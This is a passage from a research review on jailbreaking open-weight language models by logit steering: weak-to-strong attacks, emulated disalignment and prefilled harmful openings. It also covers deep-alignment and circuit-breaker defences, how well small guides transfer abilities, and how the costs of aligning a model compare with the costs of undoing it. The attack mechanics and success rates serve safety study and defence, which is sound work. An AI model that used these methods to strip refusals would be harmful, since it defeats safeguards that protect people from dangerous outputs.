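A refusal-phrase test can overcount successful attacks because it counts rambling or useless answers as successes and misses refusals in unexpected words. When Zhao and colleagues asked the unsteered 13B model questions in French, the test counted 38% of the attacks as successful. Many of those answers were probably refusals, since the average harm score was 0.90, about the level of a plain refusal in English.

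The harm scores are also rough. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 answers from the steered 13B model. The workers agreed with the phrase test about which attacks had succeeded, but their harm ratings correlated only 0.43 with the reward model and 0.47 with GPT-4. Each automatic score therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings, though Zhao and colleagues call the correlation strong. Wang and colleagues checked the same reward model against their own ratings of 120 responses and found a correlation of 0.46, with almost no agreement on the exact score beyond chance. The reward model's average was 3.22 and the human average was 1.48. A rise from 3.36 to 3.90 in the reward model's score is therefore weak evidence that an answer has become more dangerous.

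A top rating can mean little, as Zhao and colleagues' own example shows. Asked about tax fraud, the steered 70B model said that people commit it by filing a false return or none at all, and that offenders may face fines and prosecution. GPT-4 gave this answer the maximum score of 5. It gave a 4 to the small guide's answer, which opened by calling tax fraud a serious crime. Neither excerpt would help anyone evade tax. Such scores mostly reflect whether a model engages with a request, and none of these tests measured whether the answers would let a person do something they couldn't do before.

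Maths problems test more cleanly whether a large model keeps its abilities when steered, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) used 8B guides to steer a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse maths questions. It tried Zhao and colleagues' method at three strengths, and a modified rule for combining the models' probabilities. The table shows the share of 300 competition problems at each level that each model answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures.

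| Difficulty | 8B guide alone | 70B steered, original method | 70B steered, modified rule | 70B without the refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 69–72% | 79% | 70% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 46–51% | 55% | 52% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 10% | 11–15% | 19% | 22% |

On the easier problems, steering recovered essentially all of the large model's ability, far exceeding what the small guide could do. On the hardest problems, the original method did little better than the guide, and the modified rule made up most of the shortfall. These results are the best support for the premise that a steered model keeps its abilities, since the guide could not have supplied the correct answers. But the large model's refusals came from a light round of extra training on a harmless subject, and one of the two small models had matching training, so a developer's own safety training may be harder to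 undo.

### Emulated disalignment

Someone also has to produce the unsafe guide. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary 7B base model instead, the attack's success rate on the 70B model fell to 36% on AdvBench and 35% on MaliciousInstruct. They still describe these rates as high, but this version of the attack, which needs no further training, is much weaker.

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids training in another way. The method needs only a published base model and its aligned version. The base model writes the text, and the difference between the two models pushes that text further from alignment than the base model's own output. The two are usually the same size, so no small model steers a large one, but the arithmetic is the same. Since a base model already has little tendency to refuse, the experiment tests how much worse than a base model the result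 can become.

Zhou and colleagues tested four families of 7B models on three collections of user queries, each split into harmless and harmful queries, and scored the responses with two automatic classifiers. Emulated disalignment produced the highest rate of harmful responses in 43 of the 48 resulting comparisons. The five exceptions all involved harmful queries and OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores a response without the query as input.

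| Model family | Base model told to misbehave | Best average without an aligned model | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The paper reports that the method doubles the harmfulness of base models. By these averages, it multiplies harmfulness by 1.6 to 2.1. The safety-trained model accounts for only part of this increase, because a variant using only the base model came within 6 to 10 points of the full method.

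The averages also combine results for harmful and harmless queries. For Llama 2, the rate of harmful answers rose from 32% to 46% on harmful queries and from 11% to 28% on harmless ones, which is a larger proportional increase. When asked why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving, for example, the model produced a tirade against Americans. Several of the published samples are similar insults and expressions of prejudice, which are harmful but aren't what a person seeking dangerous instructions wants. Stronger steering made the output more harmful only up to a point, after which it turned into repetition and stray symbols.

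### Whether stronger alignment backfires

Based on their method, Zhou and colleagues make the broader argument that the more effort a developer puts into making a model safe, the more harm the model can do once someone reverses the direction. If this were right, safety training would itself give people a way to undo it.

To test the claim, they trained models at seven levels of alignment, from weak to very strong, and reversed each one. They also trained harmful models directly, for comparison. A separate reward model, trained on the same human preference data, scored the responses to harmful queries. Over most of the range, the results fitted the claim. Safer models became more harmful when reversed, and reversal even produced more harmful responses than direct training did.

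The pattern did not hold for the most strongly aligned models. On these, emulated disalignment was far less effective than direct training, and stronger steering widened the gap. The reversed models tended to give very short replies, which limited the harm they could do. Zhou and colleagues suspect that adjusting one token at a time is too crude for models this strongly aligned. They also note that the method worked best on the published models they tested when steering was gentle, as it did on the most strongly aligned models in the series. Developers' real models may therefore be closer to the strongly aligned end of the range, where the claim fails.

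The theory behind the method gives a further reason for doubt. With r as the reward and β as the drift penalty, reversing the aligned model at strength α produces:

P(reversed) ∝ P(base) × exp( −α × r / β )

Stronger alignment means a smaller β, but the attacker chooses the steering strength α, and only the ratio α/β matters. A model aligned half as strongly and reversed at twice the strength would give the same result. In theory, then, an attacker gains nothing from extra safety training that they couldn't get by raising α. In practice, the extra training could still help the attacker, because amplifying a weak difference also amplifies its noise.

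A comparison of published models also suggests that safety training does not backfire strongly. Llama 2 Chat had explicit safety training, whereas Vicuna learned to imitate ChatGPT. When Zhou and colleagues used each to reverse the Llama 2 base model at the same strength, the harmful rates were 42.2% with Llama 2 Chat and 41.3% with Vicuna. With the Llama 1 base model, they were 33.5% and 32.0%. The two aligned models differ in other ways, but if safety training backfired strongly, the gap would probably be larger.

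### Results on other models

Wang and colleagues reran both attacks while testing their own rival method. They used the published code with its default settings and attacked smaller models than Zhao and colleagues had. The figures are average harm ratings on AdvBench, given by a small version of GPT-4o on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Target model | No attack | Weak-to-strong | Emulated disalignment |
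|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.04 | 1.64 | 2.96 |
| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 1.21 | 1.56 | 4.22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.40 | 2.38 | 4.10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 3.04 | 3.82 | 1.26 |

Weak-to-strong steering had only modest effects on the Llama models, compared with near-total success in the original paper. Emulated disalignment made the Llama models far more harmful than weak-to-strong steering did, but it made Qwen2.5 less harmful than it was without an attack. Researchers have little reason to tune competitors' methods when they run them as baselines, so these results probably understate what a determined attacker could do, but they show that neither attack works reliably without adjustment.

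Lu and colleagues ran the most recent test, on Llama 3.3 70B and on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Steering still overcame the Llama model's refusals. On gpt-oss-120b, Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded in fewer than 30% of attacks on both test sets. Lu and colleagues' modified rule succeeded much more often, but only as often as the small unsafe guide did by itself.

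The large model, gpt-oss-120b, is unusually safe for its generation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models under 56 jailbreak techniques and ranked it among the three safest. Its resistance to the original method shows that a 2025 model can have margins that a small guide pair doesn't easily overcome, but it doesn't show that most do. Lu and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published replication on a large 2025 model, and there seems to be none on a model released in 2026.

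### Attempts at a defence

Zhao and colleagues tried a simple countermeasure on the 13B Llama 2 model. They used a short round of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, to make a set of harmful answers less likely. The model's other abilities hardly changed, with accuracy on arithmetic problems falling from 32.2% to 31.5%. Attacks that only alter how a model samples its tokens succeeded 20 to 40 percentage points less often. The success rate of weak-to-strong steering fell only 5 to 10 points from 99%, so about nine attacks in ten still succeeded. The paper's introduction gives a 20% reduction, which doesn't match its detailed results for this attack.

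The defence may have been equally strong against both kinds of attack. Weak-to-strong steering fell from 99% success to between 89% and 94%, a shift of roughly 2 in log-odds. The sampling attacks started at about 95% and fell 20 to 40 points, which is a similar shift. By this rough estimate, the training reduced the log-odds of success by the same amount each time, and weak-to-strong steering remained more successful because it started from a higher rate. A larger reduction might stop it, unless the attacker responded by steering harder.

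Later defences have tried not to rely on refusals. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who controls the token probabilities can suppress a refusal wherever it appears in the answer. They train the model to give a reply that sounds compliant but addresses a harmless version of the request, and report that this considerably lowers attack success. They tested this against an attack that forces a compliant opening and suppresses refusal words, but not against a guide pair, which might also steer the content that follows.

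Safeguards designed for open-weight models are also vulnerable to other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success against several of these safeguards from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the harm rating under weak-to-strong steering from 2.38 to 1.37, about the same as with no attack. Under emulated disalignment, the rating was 4.28, slightly higher than without the defence. In that attack the base model generates the text, so a safeguard built into the aligned version does not block it.

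## What a small guide can and cannot transfer

The attack experiments mostly measured behaviour, meaning whether and how a model answers a request. What the model can say when it answers depends on its knowledge and skill, so the third premise of the cost argument, that a steered model keeps its abilities, needs other evidence.

### Scaling the two stages of training separately

Mitchell and colleagues tested emulated fine-tuning on three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), with small models of 7 billion parameters and large base models of 65 to 180 billion. In each family they built two hybrids. The first applied the changes from tuning a small model to the outputs of a large base model, which is the usual steering arrangement, and the second applied the changes from tuning a large model to the outputs of a small base model. The second has little practical use, since anyone who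 can run it already has the large tuned model, but it isolates what tuning at a larger scale contributes.

The hybrids answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about science, history and daily life. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and estimated how likely they were to satisfy a critical user. The large base model with small-scale tuning closed nearly 70% of the factuality gap between a small tuned model and a large tuned one, but gained less in helpfulness. The small base model with large-scale tuning gained mostly in helpfulness. Knowledge therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining, and the manner of answering from fine-tuning.

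However, GPT-4 is a rough fact-checker. In a test on 100 answers, it agreed with human checkers on whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Liu and colleagues found a similar division within single answers when they analysed proxy-tuning. In arithmetic solutions by a 13B model, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 13 percentage points to the left of each equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 6 to the right, where it states the result. On misleading questions, the words that steering promoted most came from phrases that reject a false assumption, add a qualification or decline to answer.

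A small guide can also adjust behaviour by degrees. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then mixed the changes from each tuning in varying proportions. Each mixture gave a different balance of helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Replacing the 7B base model with a 70B one made the answers more helpful at the same rate of harm.

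### Why refusal is easy to shift

Refusal is unusually simple because the first few words of a response mostly settle it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began its response with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The corresponding base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's response with the opening words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma 7B base model, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. Base models learn from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so they need little more than the opening to refuse.

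Qi and colleagues then measured where aligned and base models differ. They gave both models harmful answers written by another model and computed the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the rest much as the base model does.

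Training can stop at this point because the probability of a whole response is a product:

P(harmful response) = P(first token) × P(the rest | first token)

Reducing the first factor to zero makes the product zero, even if the second stays at 1. Ordinary alignment training does little to lower the second factor, because people who write example responses don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that a reward model would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same pattern, in which the training signal stays concentrated on early tokens and leaves the model's predictions for later tokens close to the base model's.

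This helps explain how a pair of small models can shift refusals in a model ten times their size. Deciding whether to refuse takes little knowledge, and if the pair steers the opening of the response successfully, the large model can write the rest.

Later tokens in a response still carry a weak safety signal, which logit arithmetic can amplify. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, 2025) found that the divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. At each step, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. This amounts to applying the steering formula to part of the vocabulary, with the model's own base and aligned versions as the guide pair.

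The adjustment kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout the response. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens, the model gave a harmful answer 47.5% of the time without the adjustment and 0.2% with it. On nine other benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 53.3 to 48.6 on ToxiGen, and no other score changed by much more than a point. The test shows that later tokens contain a usable signal, but the guide was a full-size base model, so it remains unclear whether a pair of small models could supply one.

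*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that as a harmful response grows longer, the model's internal state becomes easier to distinguish from its state during harmless text. The signal is strong when researchers interrupt the response with another copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and much weaker in the response's ordinary tokens.

### Attempts to train deeper alignment

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. When an attacker supplied 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, also fell, from 37% to 18% on one test set and from 66% to 19% on another. The model's win rate on everyday requests, a measure of helpfulness, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the model remained vulnerable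 to anyone who could retrain it on harmful examples.

Bach and colleagues turned their decoding adjustment into a training method, which avoids running a second model for every token. They tested it against openings longer than the four tokens used in the earlier experiment.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
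| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

General abilities hardly changed in any of the four. But the starting figures depend heavily on the test. Shen and colleagues measured only 3% for Qwen3 8B when they supplied 10 or 40 tokens, so a rate from one paper is a poor guide to the rate in another.

More recent work continues in this direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does at token positions 20 to 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision. The trained model then diverges from the untrained one throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, rather than mainly in the opening words. Even so, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open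 challenge and proposes starting safety work in the first stage of training.

Deeper alignment directly counters attacks that supply the opening of a response. It protects less completely against a guide pair, which acts at every token, including those after the opening. The guide would still have to overcome the large model's margin at many positions instead of a few, which probably requires greater strength or a better guide.

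### Trivia, arithmetic and code

Abilities are harder to transfer than refusals, and Liu and colleagues showed in their other proxy-tuning experiments how much the transfer depends on the task. They tuned separate 7B guides for trivia and arithmetic. For code, they used Code Llama Python 7B, which Meta made by further training Llama 2 7B on general code and then on Python. The coding scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

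| Task | 7B guide alone | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| Arithmetic (GSM) | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |
| Python functions (CodexEval) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| Python data problems (DS-1000) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

Steering works almost perfectly for trivia, because the large model can already produce many of the answers and the guide mainly has to get it to output them in the expected form. Steering works less well for arithmetic and still less well for code, where it closes less than a third of the gap. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the steered 70B model does worse than the 7B guide alone.

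The 13B model did worse on both coding tests than the small guide did by itself. It scored 65.7 on CodexEval, compared with the guide's 68.9, and 42.8 on DS-1000, compared with 53.6.

Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula as the small code model plus the difference between the large and small base models. That difference represents what a larger model gains from general training, and they suspect it is little help to a model that has already specialised. The kind of training probably also matters. Code Llama was trained on a large body of material that was new to the 70B base model, whereas alignment training mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned.

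### Drawing out long reasoning

Some skills do transfer, if the large model already has most of what they require. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined what reinforcement learning changes when it teaches a model to solve mathematics problems. In 50 solutions by a trained 32B model, the version without that training would have chosen the same token more than 95% of the time. The exceptions were mainly tokens where the model starts to check its work, try another approach or go back over a mistake.

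If so few tokens matter, a pair of small models might be able to supply them. Ouyang and colleagues steered the Qwen2.5 32B base model with guides of three sizes, each trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the guide's own score in brackets where they reported it.

| Guide | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 52.5 | 3.3 |
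| 1.5B | 73.7 | 54.7 | 12.5 |
| 7B | 79.0 (76.3) | 58.4 (55.9) | 16.4 (15.6) |
| 14B | 80.7 (78.2) | 65.2 (58.7) | 18.3 (14.4) |
| 32B trained directly | 81.3 | 69.6 | 27.6 |

The 14B guide recovers 95% of the benefit of direct training on MATH500, the easiest of the three, and 62% on AIME, a hard competition. Larger guides do better throughout, although the 1.5B guide was at a disadvantage because the experiment's prompt did not match the one from its training. The gains look less impressive next to the bracketed figures, since the steered 32B model beats the 7B guide by only one to three points.

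The results also depend on the large model. With an 8B guide, the Llama 3.1 70B base model improved from 56.1% to 82.2% on grade-school arithmetic but only from 0% to 2.8% on AIME. A weak guide may explain part of the small gain on AIME, but a base model that solves no competition problems also has little ability for the guide to elicit.

Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5B model as a guide to steer Qwen2.5 32B, which does not normally reason at length. The guide had learned long step-by-step reasoning from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The scores on individual tests, in per cent averaged over eight attempts, show where steering helped.

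| Test | 1.5B guide alone | 32B alone | 32B steered | 32B trained on 1,000 examples | 32B trained on 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
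| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |

The science and coding rows are the best evidence that steering brings out ability the large model already has. On those rows the large model alone beats the guide by 8 and 12 points, and the steered model beats both. The guide could not have supplied the extra correct answers by itself, but it could supply the pattern of checking and starting again. In one published example, a polynomial problem whose answer is 15, the guide alone gave 100 and the large model alone gave 55. The steered model reached 15 after several false starts.

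The AIME 2025 results suggest the opposite. The steered model scored 0.4 points higher than the guide, or about one more correct answer in 240 attempts. It also solved more of the problems in four tries than the unsteered model did in sixteen. Either the large model already had the ability but repeated sampling didn't reveal it, or much of the steered model's performance came from the guide.

Forcing the large model to write past the point where it would have stopped did not have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the model often repeated its conclusion. Steering also failed at times, when the model invented contradictions or made wrong assumptions from which it never recovered. Transfer between model families was uneven. A model from LG gained 25.9 points on one set of problems, while Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B gained only 2.0 points on AMC 2023.

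*Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained the large model on the small pair's difference instead of adding that difference during decoding. In moving reasoning from a 1.7B model to an 8B one, this method scored 8.3 points higher in mathematics and 3.4 higher in code than training the 8B model to imitate the tuned small model. The difference is evidently more useful to train on than the small model's own predictions, which include its weaknesses. Training on several subjects together was less successful, as it improved mathematics and code but made the model worse at following instructions.

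### Whether a guide can carry expertise

A small guide could hold narrow expertise that the large model lacks, and the formula allows the guide to pass it on. If tuning makes a token 1,000 times as likely in the small model, steering can raise that token's probability in the large model from 0.1% to about 50%. Liu and colleagues' arithmetic guide had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and the models it steered did so more than 99.7% of the time. A guide that has learned a fact can promote it in the same way.

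Liu and colleagues tried this with recent news. They trained a 7B model on articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions, which raised its score from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with the difference between the trained and untrained 7B models raised its score from 54.2% to 56.5%. Some knowledge passed through the guide, but GPT-3.5 gained only about a quarter as many points as the guide. The conditions were also favourable, since the articles were chosen to match the questions and the model only had to pick a letter.

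So a guide can transfer expertise, but someone has to find the material and train the guide on it, and the small model can then be used without the large one. Adding a large model is worthwhile only if it contributes something else, such as broader reasoning, and the coding results show that it may contribute nothing. Steering cannot give an attacker or a defender knowledge that none of the models has, so removing knowledge before release is a different kind of safeguard from training a model to refuse. Defenders also have little to transfer if the small model cannot identify a technical request as dangerous, because safety training will then hardly change its predictions, and the difference between its predictions before and after that training will do little to make the large model refuse.

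The third premise is better supported for steering away from alignment than toward it. A developer who steers a base model needs the guide to supply everything that the second stage of training would have added, including skill at reasoning and code, and recovers only part of it. An aligned model already has those skills, so someone steering it away from its training needs to change only whether it answers. That advantage shrinks when the two models in the guide pair differ in more than their refusals, because steering then also disrupts useful behaviour. It may also shrink on difficult work, as it did on the hardest maths problems in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

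## What a fair cost comparison counts

Premise 2 of the cost argument is that a guide pair that steers away from alignment costs about the same as one that steers toward it. This is true of the calculation itself, since changing a plus to a minus adds no computation. But someone also has to make or find the guides, pay for the hardware, know how to run three models together and find out whether the result is any good. These costs may differ between steering toward alignment and steering away from it.

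A fair comparison must also give both sides the same choice of methods. Misalignment seems to take far fewer resources when alignment is produced by full training and undone with a guide pair. Most of that difference is between training and steering, and a developer can also use steering to align a model.

### The items on each side

The main one-off cost is the guide pair, which is sometimes free. Liu and colleagues downloaded theirs for the alignment experiment. For trivia and arithmetic, they trained their own 7B guides on four A100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor. Training the 70B model directly took 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The paper gives no training times, so these figures can't be converted into prices.

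A free pair of small models doesn't help both sides equally. Developers can steer toward alignment with a small aligned model that someone else has already paid to train. An attacker needs a small model that doesn't refuse, because Zhao and colleagues' attack was much weaker with an ordinary base model in that role. But the first developer to build a small aligned model has to decide what it should refuse and collect training examples. Song and colleagues used about 31,000. An attacker can often reuse that aligned model as half of the pair.

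The skill required is harder to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. No one seems to have published a measurement of how long a newcomer would need to set up steering toward either alignment or misalignment.

| Item | Developer aligning a model | User undoing alignment | State of the figures |
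|---|---|---|---|
| Guide pair | Free if a suitable pair is public, otherwise the cost of training a small model | Free but weak with a base model, otherwise the cost of a small model that doesn't refuse | Hardware reported for harmless guides, prices missing |
| Extra computation per token, 70B model | 20% with two 7B guides, 3.7% with two 1.3B guides | The same | Calculated |
| Extra memory for weights, 70B model | 28 GB with two 7B guides | The same | Calculated |
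| Delay | 1.42 to 1.63 times as long (70B model, 7B guides) | About twice as long (8B model, 1B guides) | Measured, but on different models |
| Skill | Engineers the developer already employs | Ability to run three models together | Missing |
| Checking | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests and general ability | The user's own task | Missing |
| Failures tolerated | Very few, across all users | Many, if the user can spot them | No agreed figure |
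| Upkeep | New checks after each later round of training | None for a downloaded copy | Loss of safety measured, cost missing |

### Computation, delay and memory

A dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The overhead of steering, r, is therefore the guides' combined size divided by the size of the large model:

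r = (parameters in both guides) / (parameters in the large model)

Two 7B guides beside a 70B model add an overhead of 14/70, or 20%. Two 1.3B guides add 2.6/70, or 3.7%. The overhead is the same whether the program adds or subtracts the difference between the guides' logits, because it computes the same three sets of logits either way.

Steering increases running time by more than the parameter count predicts. When Liu and colleagues generated 512 tokens, steering increased the time from 56 to 88 seconds for the 70B model and from 16 to 42 seconds for the 13B model. For the 13B model, the parameter count predicts a factor of 2.1, but the measured factor was 2.5. This is probably because small models still run their layers one after another and don't have proportionately fewer layers. A trial version that ran the three models at the same time took about as long as a tuned model alone, but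 it needed three processors instead of one.

Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so the weights of a 70B model fill 140 GB and two 7B guides add 28 GB. *Pseudo Relevance Feedback is Enough to Close the Gap* (2025), a study of search systems, lists minimum graphics memory of 20 GB for an 8B model and 161 GB for a 70B one. A developer who wants to offer a 70B model has to pay for its memory anyway, so steering adds only the cost of the guides. But if a user wants the large model solely for a harmful purpose, theTOTAL should include its memory too. Zhao and colleagues' small guide answered almost as many harmful requests by itself as the steered large model did, and a model of about that size needs roughly an eighth of the large model's memory. The extra memory is worth paying for only if the large model's answers are enough of an improvement.

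### When steering is cheaper than fine-tuning

Steering adds a cost to every token, whereas fine-tuning the large model is a single expense. Let F be the cost of fine-tuning and c the cost of running the large model for one token. Steering then adds r × c per token, and the two methods cost the same after N tokens:

N = F / (r × c)

Suppose fine-tuning costs $100, the large model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and steering has an overhead of 0.2. These prices are illustrative. Steering then adds 20 cents per million tokens, so it is cheaper than fine-tuning below 500 million tokens, or about a million answers of 500 tokens each. With the 1.3B guides, the break-even point rises to about 2.7 billion tokens.

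Few individuals need a million answers, but a service that generates a billion tokens a day would reach 500 million tokens in twelve hours. Steering therefore suits low-volume uses, which probably include most misuse by individuals, while a developer with many users will usually do better to train the model. However, steering can never save more than F. If fine-tuning costs $100, a low-volume user saves at most $100 by steering instead.

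The formula leaves out the cost of making the guides. If that cost is G, the numerator becomes F − G. At G = $40 the break-even point falls to 300 million tokens, and if the guides cost as much as fine-tuning, steering never saves money. Steering compares better if one pair of guides can steer several large models, because G is paid only once while fine-tuning costs F for each model.

A larger model costs more to run, but the guides are a smaller fraction of it. The two effects cancel, since r × c is just the cost of running the guides. Only F grows. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so for a large model with P parameters, guides with g parameters each and D tokens of data, the break-even point in computation is:

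N = 6PD / 4g = 1.5 × (P/g) × D

The break-even point is 15 times the amount of training data for a 70B model with 7B guides, and 150 times for a 700B model with the same guides. Steering's computational advantage therefore grows with the size of the large model, as long as the guides still work across the wider size gap. Fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added parameters lower F, which lowers the break-even point.

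Sparse mixture-of-experts models change the result considerably, because they send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has 120 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token. Two 7B guides would then add 233% to the computation instead of 20%, and two 1.3B guides would add 43%. Training computation also depends mainly on the parameters in use, so P in the formula becomes 6 billion, and the break-even point with 7B guides falls to 1.3 times the training data. If the tuned guide had to be trained on the same data, steering would always take more computation than full fine-tuning, because the guide is larger than the active part of the model it steers. Steering would still need less memory, since full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for each of the 120 billion parameters.

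A developer can also start with steering and later train its effect into the model, which replaces extra computation on every token with a one-off training run. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a blend of the logits of its original and aligned versions. Their 1.5B reasoning model then needed 55% fewer tokens with no loss of performance. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026), which studies guidance in another type of language model, cautions that such training isn't always feasible, because it can require considerable computing power, as well as data that the developer of an open-weight model never released.

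### Different standards of success

Steering a large model toward alignment takes the same computation as steering it toward misalignment, but alignment has to succeed more reliably. A service that refused 99.9% of a million harmful requests would still answer a thousand. To answer only ten, it would have to refuse 99.999%, which means raising the log-odds of refusal from 6.9 to 11.5, even for requests that nobody thought to test.

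A person undoing alignment may need only one useful answer. If steering works on one attempt in five, that person needs five attempts on average, and the tokens cost less than a cent at the prices above.

Developers also have to keep the model useful. Shen and colleagues' guidance made Qwen3 harder to attack but less useful on harmless requests that looked suspicious. Someone removing refusals for a single purpose can ignore damage to everything else the model does.

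This advantage depends on the user recognising a good answer. Someone who wants insults can judge them at a glance, but someone who wants technical instructions they couldn't have written may not notice a mistake, and retrying doesn't help if they can't tell which attempt was right. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only 11% of the time. For difficult tasks, checking could take more of the user's effort than anything else, and the published attack experiments don't measure it.

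Alignment also needs upkeep, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen at random. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they instead chose examples that required only moderate changes to the model, the rates were 5.8% and 4.9%. Developers who adapt their models regularly have to keep paying for such selection and for new safety tests. A user with a downloaded copy that no longer refuses can avoid these expenses by leaving the model unchanged.

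### Elasticity and inverse alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* for a more basic asymmetry, in training rather than steering. They claim that training a model away from alignment is easier than training it toward alignment, because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from their first, much larger body of training text. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a spring.

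The corresponding operation is inverse alignment. A developer trains a model on an alignment dataset, and someone then trains the aligned model on a far smaller dataset that brings its behaviour back to within some small distance of the original model's. Elasticity consists of resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a model to return to that behaviour faster the further alignment has moved it.

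The explanation treats a language model as a data compressor. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts a text well can also store it compactly. Training on several datasets then resembles finding one code for all of them, and the largest dataset has the most influence on that code. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Ji and colleagues derive this relation for what happens when someone adds a small amount of new data:

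rate of change on alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of change on pretraining data

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large, the model's fit to the alignment data should change on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

The test of resistance used three base models, each fine-tuned separately on three datasets and saved at three points during training. Earlier versions were then trained on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when later versions learned from earlier ones. On the safety data, though, seven of the nine gaps were below 6%, and one was 0.3%. The loss may also have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict, rather than because the model was being pulled back toward them.

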